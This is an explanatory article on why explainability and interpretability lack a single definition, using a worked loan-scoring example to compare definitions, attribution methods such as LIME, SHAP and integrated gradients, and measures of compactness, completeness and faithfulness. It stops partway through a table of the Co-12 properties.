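# Why explainability and interpretability have no single definition, and how they depend on application and user

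## What does it mean to explain or interpret a model?

Explainability and interpretability refer to how well people can understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) system works or why it produced a particular output. Some researchers treat the two words as synonyms and others distinguish them, and neither has a generally accepted definition. An explanation is an account, in words, numbers, pictures or rules, of how a model works or why it gave an output. The research field that develops such explanations is often called explainable AI. It grew quickly in the 2010s, as banks, hospitals and courts adopted software whose workings the people affected could not understand.

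A model is a procedure for turning an input into an output. In machine learning, a learning algorithm produces this procedure from a large collection of examples, instead of a programmer writing it out. Each example pairs an input with the right output, and the algorithm adjusts a set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's outputs are mostly right. A trained model is the procedure with its weights fixed. Other software may then act on the output, as when a spam filter deletes every message whose predicted probability of being spam exceeds a threshold.

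Models learn whatever correlations their training examples contain, including accidental ones. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) gives the example of a photo collection in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A model trained on it may label every orange object a basketball and still do well on test photos with the same pattern. The fault doesn't show up in the accuracy score, which is one reason people want to see how a model arrives at its outputs.

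### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a linear model, which multiplies each fact about the applicant (a "feature") by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The average applicant gets 62 points, and the bank accepts anyone with at least 60. One applicant gets 52 and is refused. Real lenders use similar models. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models with logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model, and Lipton notes that the company gives interpretability as a reason.

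| Feature | Weight | Average applicant | This applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt (thousands of dollars) | −1 | 8 | 20 | −12 |
| Yearly income (thousands of dollars) | +0.5 | 40 | 52 | +6 |
| Late payments | −2.5 | 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Years in job | +1 | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Years at address | +0.5 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

Each figure in the last column comes from one small calculation:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

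The applicant owes $12,000 more than the average, and each extra $1,000 lowers the score by one point, so debt contributes −12. Time at address adds half a point per year, but the applicant is four years below the average, so it contributes −2. The five contributions add up to −10, which is the gap between 62 and 52.

The contributions always add up in this way. The model starts every applicant with a fixed 44.5 points, and subtracting the average applicant's score from this applicant's cancels those points and leaves only the contributions. Molnar (2025) sets out the algebra for any linear model in *Shapley Values*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Measuring from the average matters because the raw products mislead. Income adds 26 points to this applicant's score (0.5 × 52), but it also adds 20 points to the average applicant's.

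An explanation also depends on which average the prediction is compared with. Molnar trained a model to tell female penguins from male ones and asked why it gave one male bird a low probability of being female. Several features pointed to male when the bird was compared with penguins of all species, but its body weight was the main reason when it was compared only with its own species. Likewise, the bank's 52 points would break down differently if the comparison were with first-time borrowers instead of all applicants, even though the model and the score would be the same.

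### Which models can a person read?

The loan model consists of six numbers, and anyone can check its result by hand. A short list of rules is as easy to follow. For example, a bank might refuse everyone with more than two late payments, then refuse any remaining applicants who owe more than $15,000, and accept the rest. An applicant could read down the list and find the rule that decided their application. Lipton describes a strict test of whether a person can follow a model, which requires them to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time, using the input and the weights.

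A large neural network fails that test badly. Its many layers each multiply their inputs by learned weights and then apply a non-linear transformation. One prediction can involve millions of multiplications, as Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, another chapter of the textbook. A person would have to keep track of how all those weights interact, so a printout of every weight would not help the applicant understand the bank's decision.

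A model's size affects how easily people can understand it at least as much as its type does. An unwieldy rule list, a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many features may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so Lipton denies that any type of model is interpretable in itself. Molnar would call only the simplest models "entirely interpretable", if any. In a larger model, people can still read one rule or one weight, or trace the path to one prediction. Even a single weight needs careful interpretation, though. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

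Researchers call an explanation of a single output "local" and an explanation of the whole model "global". In the loan example, the weights apply to every applicant but the contributions vary between applicants, so the two can give different impressions of which features matter. An applicant with exactly average debt gets a contribution of zero from debt, even if debt moves scores more than anything else across the bank's customers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the point for models in general that an explanation can be accurate around one input and wrong elsewhere. One common global method shuffles the values of one feature across the dataset and measures how much the model's errors increase.

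### Kinds of explanation

An inherently interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, a short rule list or a linear model with few features, is built so that people can follow how it works. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) observe in *Interpretable machine learning* that restricting a model's form leaves fewer candidates to choose from, which reduces accuracy little when the pattern in the data is fairly simple but may reduce it a good deal when the pattern is complicated.

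The alternative is to train whatever model predicts best and then produce a post-hoc explanation. This doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but the explanation is separate from the model and may describe it wrongly.

Many post-hoc methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, as in the last column of the loan table. Two methods come up constantly:

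- LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on them and fits a small linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The weights of the small model are the explanation: in the paper's illustration, sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players: it adds the features one at a time, averages over every possible order, and assigns to each feature the change in the expected output when it joins. For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, this gives exactly the weight-times-distance figures in the loan table.

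When the input is an image, the attribution can be a saliency map, which highlights the regions where a change would most affect the output. The usual method computes, for each pixel, how fast the output changes as that pixel changes. Lipton warns that such a map holds only for that exact image, since changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. If the applicant had owed $8,000 less, the score would have been 60 and the bank would have made the loan. SHAP values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, so on their own they do not show what change would have altered the output. Molnar cautions that a positive SHAP value for a feature does not mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction.

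The boundary between inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanation methods is loose. Multiplying each weight of a linear model by the difference between an applicant's feature value and the average is just a way of reading an inherently interpretable model. But the results are also Shapley values, which SHAP estimates for a neural network. Molnar takes cases like this as a sign that interpretability is a fuzzy concept and advises readers to accept that.

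People who ask for explanations also differ in what they want to know. The refused applicant may want to learn what to change before applying again, or may suspect that one of the three late payments belongs to somebody else and want grounds to contest the decision. The bank's engineer already has the weights, and would ask whether losing 2 points for a recent house move reflects a real risk of default or an accident of the training data, and whether the model makes the same mistake with other people. A regulator would ask whether the bank treats some group of people unlawfully. Time at address might stand in for age or recent immigration, and checking this requires comparing thousands of decisions, because one applicant's five contributions can't settle it. Murdoch and colleagues describe similar differences in genomics, where a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each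 want a different interpretation of the same model, and all of these interpretations can be consistent with each other.

### From MYCIN to explainable AI

The builders of expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules written down by or with human specialists, faced this variety of questions in the 1970s. One such system, MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, advised doctors on infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At the weekly research meetings, the team realized that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. The first journal article on MYCIN, in 1973, included this feature.

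The later version had two commands, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program prints a rule. The printout lists three facts about the organism already on record, including its rod shape, and adds that if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again displays the next goal in the chain, which is to identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction, tracing a fact back to the rule that produced it or to an earlier answer from the doctor.

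Physicians valued this kind of access. In a survey of 200 of them, the project's members found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. Students got much less from it. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes the attempt to reuse MYCIN's rules in a teaching program called GUIDON. One rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule is short, anyone can read it, and the program does use it, but it leaves out that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule is enough to remind a doctor who already knows this, but it doesn't teach a student why the drug is forbidden.

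The team also collected simple questions that could mean four or five things, depending partly on what the user already knew. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) responded with a prototype that adjusted its explanations to the user, using ratings of how complex and how important each piece of knowledge was.

Meanwhile, other researchers were replacing hand-written rules with rules that a program learns from examples, and they had to decide what counted as a good result. Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, wanted learned results to be comprehensible and close in form to what a human expert might write about the same cases. Because any set of examples fits a practically unlimited number of hypotheses, Michalski also concluded that a learning program needs some criterion for preferring one to another. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*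 (2018) recounts that Michalski named simplicity as the typical criterion. Clark and Niblett, who designed the rule learner CN2, likewise wanted rules to be as short as possible "for the sake of comprehensibility", assuming that shorter rules are easier to understand.

The field then stopped treating comprehensibility as part of success for a time. Definitions of machine learning in the 1990s tended to keep only accuracy, which was easier to measure. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* says this change moved the field towards statistical methods and away from readable rules.

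Interest returned in the 2010s, when the most accurate models were often neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and when journalists and politicians were asking whether automated decisions about credit and bail were fair. The American defence research agency DARPA funded a programme called Explainable AI. To illustrate the technical need for explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. New methods followed quickly, and many of their inventors called the results interpretable without further argument. Lipton reviewed this literature and found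 that few authors had said precisely what they meant by "interpretable".

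## Why do published definitions disagree?

Published definitions of interpretability differ in what a person must be able to understand. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision" and credits the definition to a survey by Biran and Cotton. Clinciu and Hastie (2019), in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, quote a different sentence from Biran and Cotton, under which people must be able to understand a system's operations. This second requirement is harder to meet, because the refused loan applicant can learn that debt caused the refusal without knowing how the bank's system operates.

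Another definition requires people to predict outputs. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) call a method interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They wanted to summarize large image collections by showing people a few typical pictures, called prototypes, and a few atypical ones, called criticisms. In a pilot study, four people assigned new animal pictures to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 56% with the full sets of pictures. But they were fastest with prototypes alone, taking 1.04 minutes per question compared with 1.37 when criticisms were added. Four people are too few to establish either difference, but if accuracy and speed do conflict, the definition doesn't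 say how much accuracy a user may give up for speed.

Kim soon co-wrote a much looser definition in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). It requires only that someone can explain a system to a human or present it "in understandable terms". Doshi-Velez and Kim adapted this from Merriam-Webster's entry for "interpret". They concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive" and propose experiments to find out which explanations work for which tasks.

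Some definitions apply to the model instead of the explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) usually calls a model "interpretable" only if it is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. For instance, a bank might require that an extra late payment never raises a credit score. Rudin expects no all-purpose definition, because the constraints that help in one field may not help in another. Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either proprietary or "too complicated for any human to comprehend".

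Murdoch and colleagues focus more on the subject being modeled. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models for "the extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". They consider knowledge relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem.

ISO and IEC, two organizations that write international technical standards, define explainability in their September 2025 specification TS 6254 as a property of an AI system that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). They acknowledge that the field uses its terms inconsistently, and they choose "explainability" as an umbrella term so that the guidance applies whichever word a regulation contains.

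Transparency has its own standard, ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which classifies the information that different parties may need about an AI system. iTeh's catalogue entry for the standard, *EN ISO/IEC 12792* (2025), lists the system's intended purposes, limitations, inputs and performance measures as part of this information. A supplier could disclose all of it without making any of the system's decisions understandable. The terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022) also treats predictability and explainability separately, whereas Kim and colleagues define interpretability as being able to predict the results.

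### Why people want interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton starts from the reasons people want interpretability. Computing an accuracy score requires only the model's predictions and the correct answers. Anyone who has the score and still asks for an interpretation must want something the score doesn't measure. For example, a company may want a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics.

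Lipton finds five such aims in the literature, and trust is the vaguest. If trust means confidence that a model predicts well, a high enough accuracy score is enough to establish it, and interpretability adds nothing. Trust may instead mean feeling at ease with the model, or being willing to give it control. If it means willingness to give up control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many, because people lose little by handing control to a model that errs only where they would have erred too.

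Scientists often hope for clues about causes. A simple regression can show an association between thalidomide use and birth defects, and researchers can then test whether it is causal. Other users worry about whether a model will still work under new conditions. Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Their risk really was lower, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might withdraw the treatment that had kept the risk low. The remaining aims are to inform human decisions, for example by showing a doctor similar past cases, and to check that decisions are fair.

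These aims require different explanations. Seeing similar cases can help a doctor without revealing anything about how the model works, but the hospital can catch the asthma problem only if someone sees how the model uses asthma.

Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, which they distinguish from ordinary uncertainty. An engineer can quantify the uncertainty about a missile's position, but can't list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. In their view, software that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works. They also note that once researchers had formal criteria for some kinds of fairness and privacy, they could work on those directly, without interpretability. If this is right, "interpretability" covers whatever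 people want from a model and cannot yet measure, so there is little reason to expect a single definition to fit it.

### Four properties under one name

Lipton then separates the properties that authors have proposed to meet these aims. Simulatability is a strict requirement that a person be able to work through every calculation in the whole model. Decomposability requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The loan model has this property, but would lose it if the bank replaced income with an anonymous or heavily processed feature. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at one solution, even on datasets nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

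Lipton groups these three under transparency and contrasts them with post-hoc interpretability, which includes explanations through words, pictures, saliency maps and comparisons to similar examples. People are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, because they can explain their decisions but nobody can follow the brain processes behind them. The process that produces an explanation may also differ from the one that produced the decision. Such explanations can mislead. Lipton gives the example of college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to virtues such as leadership and so disguised racial or gender discrimination. A developer who tunes explanations until users like them might also produce misleading ones.

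Whether linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks, as many authors claim, depends on which property is meant. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency. To match a network's accuracy, however, they often need heavily processed features, which make them less decomposable, while the network can work on raw inputs that people recognize. Networks also learn internal representations that researchers can visualize or use to find similar cases. Lipton concludes that interpretability is not one concept and that anyone making a claim about it must first define it.

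Later authors kept Lipton's terms but changed their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, treats the three kinds of transparency as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. A linear model with two features called A and B is simulatable because anyone can calculate its output, but if nobody knows what A and B stand for, its parts have no intuitive meaning and it isn't decomposable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe how a model produces its output, instead of how it was trained. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the term in much the same way, so two papers can call a model algorithmically transparent and mean different things.

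### Two test cases

Suppose the bank publishes a decision tree with 4,999 nodes, of which 2,499 are yes/no questions and 2,500 are final answers. If the tree is balanced, reaching any answer takes 11 or 12 questions, so an applicant could check every step leading to a refusal in a few minutes.

Nobody could keep a large decision tree in mind, however simple each question is. For models like this, Lipton suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation behind a single prediction. The tree satisfies only the second. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes limiting the tree's depth as a way to satisfy both. A tree with at most four yes-or-no questions on any path has at most 16 possible answers.

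Now suppose the bank uses a secret neural network instead and truthfully tells the applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had owed $8,000 less. The applicant understands this at once but learns nothing else about the network.

| Requirement | Published tree | Secret network with a true counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the cause of a decision (Miller) | Yes, by tracing the path | Yes, for one cause |
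| Predict results correctly and efficiently (Kim and colleagues) | Yes with the tree at hand, no from memory | Only for this applicant and this change |
| Receive it in understandable terms (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Yes for one decision, no for the whole tree | Yes for one decision |
| Follow a suitably constrained model (Rudin) | Doubtful: readable rules, but too many | No |
| Gain relevant knowledge about the data (Murdoch and colleagues) | Depends on the audience and problem | Doubtful: useful to the applicant, but reveals little about the data |
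| Comprehend the reasons for behaviour (ISO/IEC) | Yes for one decision, no for the whole system | One reason for one decision |
| Simulatability (Lipton) | Yes by computation, no by size | No |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Yes, if the features are meaningful | No |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | Depends on the learning algorithm | No |
| Post-hoc interpretability (Lipton) | Not supplied, though the bank could add it | Yes |

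The counterfactual fits Miller's account of explanation. Miller reviewed research in psychology and philosophy and found that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and expect one or two causes rather than a complete list. The counterfactual explains why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it, and names one cause. The tree gives the applicant a dozen conditions without indicating which one to change.

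*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) likewise argues that readable models in general do not display their counterfactuals. The applicant might have to compare the paths to hundreds of favourable answers to find the smallest change that would secure the loan. Leblanc therefore recommends explaining interpretable models too, instead of treating explanation as a substitute for them.

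Rudin would reject the secret network, but one of Rudin's best-known arguments doesn't apply here. Rudin holds that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", since a perfectly accurate one would be equal to the model and could replace it. That argument concerns explanations that are themselves models built to imitate the black box. A single counterfactual doesn't imitate the model, and it can be exactly true. Rudin's other objection, that explanations often leave out too much, does apply, because the applicant can't tell what would have happened with $4,000 less debt and a higher income. The tree doesn't clearly satisfy Rudin either. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven items at once, and 2,499 questions may well be too complicated for any human to comprehend, so by that criterion the tree could still be a black box even if the bank published it in full.

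The prediction test gives an unclear result for the tree because Kim and colleagues' wording leaves open whether the user may consult the model. Later papers are more specific. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) calls a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and in one of its tests, people see examples with explanations before making predictions about different examples. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), users must likewise infer rules from past cases and apply them to future ones. An applicant who had seen a few paths through the tree would probably fail both tests.

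### Words and substance

Part of the disagreement is only about vocabulary. Miller equates interpretability with explainability. *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) separates them. It calls a model interpretable if people can trace its decisions, and explainable if someone can give an understandable account of it, even when nobody can trace its exact logic. In those terms, each decision of the bank's tree is interpretable, while the secret network is only explainable. Miller could agree with the facts about both models and object only to the labels.

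Surveys of the terminology haven't settled the disagreement. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) lists six papers that equate explainability and interpretability and eight that distinguish them. It counts Clinciu and Hastie among the six, although they call interpreting and explaining "fundamentally different" activities and warn against using the terms interchangeably. It lists Lipton once on each side. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, Rudin and colleagues (2021) complain that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, and that even they find the literature hard to follow. An author can avoid this confusion by describing the property in question, as Lipton did, or by choosing one umbrella term, as ISO and IEC did.

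Published definitions disagree about what an explanation should describe, and better vocabulary would not settle this. Miller's definition concerns a single decision, Rudin's concerns a whole model, and Murdoch and colleagues' concerns relationships in the data. The choice affected a public controversy over COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model can reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS does not use it. Rudin would call such a model a summary of predictions instead of an explanation. A summary can still be useful, since a court may need to know how the scores differ between racial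 groups, but it does not show how COMPAS calculates them.

Definitions also differ in who has to understand the model. Miller refers to "an observer" and Doshi-Velez and Kim refer to "a human", either of which could be anyone. Murdoch and colleagues and ISO/IEC require a specified audience, so the same tree could be explainable to the bank's programmers but not to its customers. Leblanc goes further and treats interpretability as an opinion, so two people who examine the same model may reasonably disagree about whether it is interpretable.

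The disagreement about what counts as success may be the hardest to resolve. Doshi-Velez and Kim require only that a person understands the explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* warns that an oversimplified explanation can be easier to understand and still mislead the user about the model. Physicists sometimes use "interpretable" to mean that they can deliberately alter a model's components, one of several meanings recorded in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025).

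*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring an interpretation to predict what a model will do in untested conditions. Its example is a translation model that handles gender badly, either because it uses a person's profession as a proxy for gender or because it uses gender directly. A reader might find both interpretations understandable, and both hold up when researchers repeat the analysis. But they lead to different predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and only testing those predictions can show which fault an engineer should repair.

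## What are compactness, completeness and faithfulness, and do they conflict?

Compactness is the size of an explanation, completeness is how much of its subject it covers, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes the model. People can discuss these properties without agreeing on what "interpretable" means, and an explanation can have one without the others. "Debt lowered your score by 12 points" explains the refused loan compactly and faithfully, but not completely, because it leaves out four of the five features.

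Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues borrowed two of these ideas from formal logic in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013). In logic, a system is sound if everything it can prove is true and complete if it can prove every truth. They call an explanation sound, which here means faithful, to the extent that each part of it describes the system truthfully ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system ("the whole truth").

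### Compactness

Researchers usually measure compactness by counting something. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 361 papers from twelve computer science conferences and found that some researchers counted the features in an explanation, while others counted the rules in a set or measured the average number of steps down a decision tree. For counterfactual explanations, researchers usually measure how many features would have to change, or by how much.

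These counts can lead to different conclusions. The bank's published tree has 4,999 nodes, but no path through it has more than 12 questions. A feature count also ignores how hard each feature is to understand, so an explanation that uses only one obscure index would score better than one that uses income and debt.

Description length lets us compare rules, weights and trees on a single scale. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity. No general procedure can calculate it exactly, and a short program may be hard to read, so it is more useful for proving theorems than for judging an explanatory letter to a loan applicant.

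### Faithfulness

Many tests of faithfulness delete or alter part of the input and measure how the output changes. If an attribution is faithful, removing the features with the largest numbers should change the output most. The loan table passes this test perfectly, because resetting the applicant's debt to the average raises the score by 12 points and resetting late payments raises it by 5. Images are harder to test this way because blacking out pixels produces pictures unlike any in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

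Another test replaces the model's weights with random numbers and generates the explanation again. If a saliency map looks the same afterwards, it can't have depended on what the model had learned. Nauta and colleagues point out that a method may pass this test and still be wrong. Researchers can also try a method on a model they already understand, or train a model on artificial data with a known pattern. One team made pictures of flowers whose classes differed only in colour, then checked whether the explanations highlighted the coloured part. The same method sometimes does well on one test and badly on another.

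Some papers instead measure "fidelity", how often an explanation's predictions match the model's. Nauta and colleagues argue that this measures completeness rather than faithfulness, because two procedures can give the same outputs for different reasons. For example, ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS could match COMPAS's predictions without calculating them the same way.

### Four meanings of completeness

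Authors agree less about completeness than about the other two properties. Kulesza and colleagues use it to mean describing the whole system. A printout of every weight and calculation in a neural network would be complete, but nobody could use it. Nauta and colleagues call this "reasoning-completeness" and distinguish it from "output-completeness", which requires only enough information to account for the output. To test output-completeness, a researcher can give the model only the highlighted part of an image and check whether it makes the same decision. A single relevant pixel may be a correct explanation but is unlikely to pass this test. Highlighting the full image always passes but probably gives most pixels the wrong importance.

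**Attributions that add up.** In work on feature attribution, completeness is an equation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its output for a chosen baseline:

sum of attributions = f(x) − f(baseline)

In the loan example, the baseline is the average applicant and the equation is −10 = 52 − 62. Lundberg and Lee call nearly the same property "local accuracy" and measure from the model's expected output. They show that LIME can violate it with its usual settings. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the property most useful when the number itself matters, as with an insurance premium, and less useful when a program only picks the most likely label.

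Their own method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and tracks how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way:

attribution = (feature's value − baseline value) × average sensitivity along the line

For a linear model, the sensitivity is constant and equals the feature's weight, so the formula reduces to the one for the loan table. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. A black pixel then equals its baseline, so its attribution is always zero, even if its darkness was important to the prediction.

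Two methods can assign credit that adds up to the correct total but divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is 0 and 0 and the input is 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input. The first number is always the smaller along that line, so it gets all the credit. Shapley values change one number at a time and average over both orders. In each order, the first change leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each number gets half the credit. Both answers add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

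*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that replacing the straight line in integrated gradients with any other path from the baseline to the input still gives attributions that satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line was special because it alone treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the method's claims of uniqueness. One of the paper's own proofs singles out the method by combining completeness with three further requirements, and another uses a different set of requirements that omits completeness.

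**Concepts that recover the prediction.** Instead of pixels, some explanations use concepts, such as wheels or stripes, that researchers find inside a neural network. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, call a set of concepts complete if it contains enough information to recover the model's predictions:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (model's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

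Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the best predictions from the concepts alone are right 80% of the time. The score is (80 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 0.75.

This score does not always rise steadily as an explanation gets longer. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that answers yes when an odd number of concepts are present. Each concept is present half the time, independently of the rest. A person who knows about every concept but one still has only an even chance of predicting the answer, so the score stays at zero until the last concept is added, then jumps to one. Yeh and colleagues also warn that a complete set of concepts may make no sense to people.

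Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect this meaning with the adding-up one. Many methods compress a network's internal state into a few concepts, rebuild the state from them and run the rest of the network on the rebuilt version. The concept contributions then describe the rebuilt prediction, which may differ from the original. If the original score is 10, the rebuilt score is 9 and the contributions add up to 8.5, then 1 point of the total error comes from rebuilding and 0.5 from adding up. Kůr and colleagues prove that the adding-up error disappears when the steps from concepts to output are linear. The rebuilding error can remain, so the contributions may add up exactly to the rebuilt score but not to the original.

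Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether an explanation covers enough of the model's behaviour, evidence or decision logic for its intended use. Their example is a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion the radiologist had already found in a mammogram (a breast X-ray). The map doesn't identify risk factors or help anyone make a diagnosis or decide what to do next.

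*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that helps radiologists decide whether a patient needs a biopsy. Doctors recommend one for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being malignant, and most biopsies turn out benign. The edge of the lesion is an important clue. It may be smooth, blurred or spiky, and spikes are a typical sign of cancer. A map that highlights the whole lesion doesn't show whether the model relied on the edge or on something else. The paper compares this with highlighting a vase in a photograph, which helps show whether the photograph contains a vase but not whether the vase is Roman or Asian. The system instead compares parts of the lesion's edge with typical past cases and predicts the type of edge before it estimates malignancy.

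The highlighted region may be exactly the one the model used, so the map can be faithful and still useless to this radiologist. It might be enough for an engineer checking that the model uses the lesion rather than a label in the corner of the image. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely sufficient. They allow for exceptions, such as when someone only needs to know whether to rely on a particular output.

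### Shortening the loan explanation

The loan example shows that these measures can disagree even for a simple model. The five contributions add up to −10. Ignoring signs, they total 28 points (12 + 6 + 5 + 3 + 2), so completeness could also be measured as the share of those 28 points that an explanation includes.

| Features mentioned | Sum of contributions | Distance from −10 | Share of the 28 points |
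|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −12 | 2 | 43% |
| Debt, late payments | −17 | 7 | 61% |
| Debt, income | −6 | 4 | 64% |
| Debt, income, late payments | −11 | 1 | 82% |
| All five | −10 | 0 | 100% |

A bank that wants to give two reasons for refusing the loan would probably choose debt and late payments. Together they cover 61% of the points, but they add up to −17, which exaggerates the gap by 7 points. The applicant would not learn that income and years in the job both counted in their favour. Adding late payments to debt raises the share of points covered from 43% to 61% but moves the sum further from −10, so one measure of completeness improves while the other worsens.

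Every row in the table is faithful, because each contribution is the one the model calculates. The bank could easily make the two-reason version add up by lying. It could report −7 for debt and −3 for late payments, which is short and sums to exactly −10, but both numbers would be false.

The counterfactual, that owing $8,000 less would add the missing 8 points, is shorter still. It gives the applicant something to do, but it omits the other four features. An applicant who disputes one of the three late payments can't tell from it that removing the payment would add only 2.5 points and not reverse the refusal. Even removing all three would raise the score to only 59.5.

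A counterfactual can be just as short and true but still be worthless. The bank would also have made the loan if the applicant had lived at the same address for 16 years longer. Some researchers covered in the review by Nauta and colleagues penalize such advice by scoring how hard each feature would be for the person to change. The score can be infinite, as it is for becoming younger.

### The Co-12 properties

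People want more from an explanation than compactness, completeness and faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues collected twelve properties from earlier work and named them the "Co-12" because each begins with "Co". They call faithfulness "correctness" and divide the list into properties of an explanation's content, its presentation and its relation to the user.

| Group | Property | Meaning | Loan example |
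|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Faithfulness to the model | Debt really does lower the score by 12 |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers | Five contributions instead of two |
| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs have identical explanations | Two applicants with the same figures get the same table |
| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs have similar explanations | Another $100 of debt changes one contribution by 0.1 |
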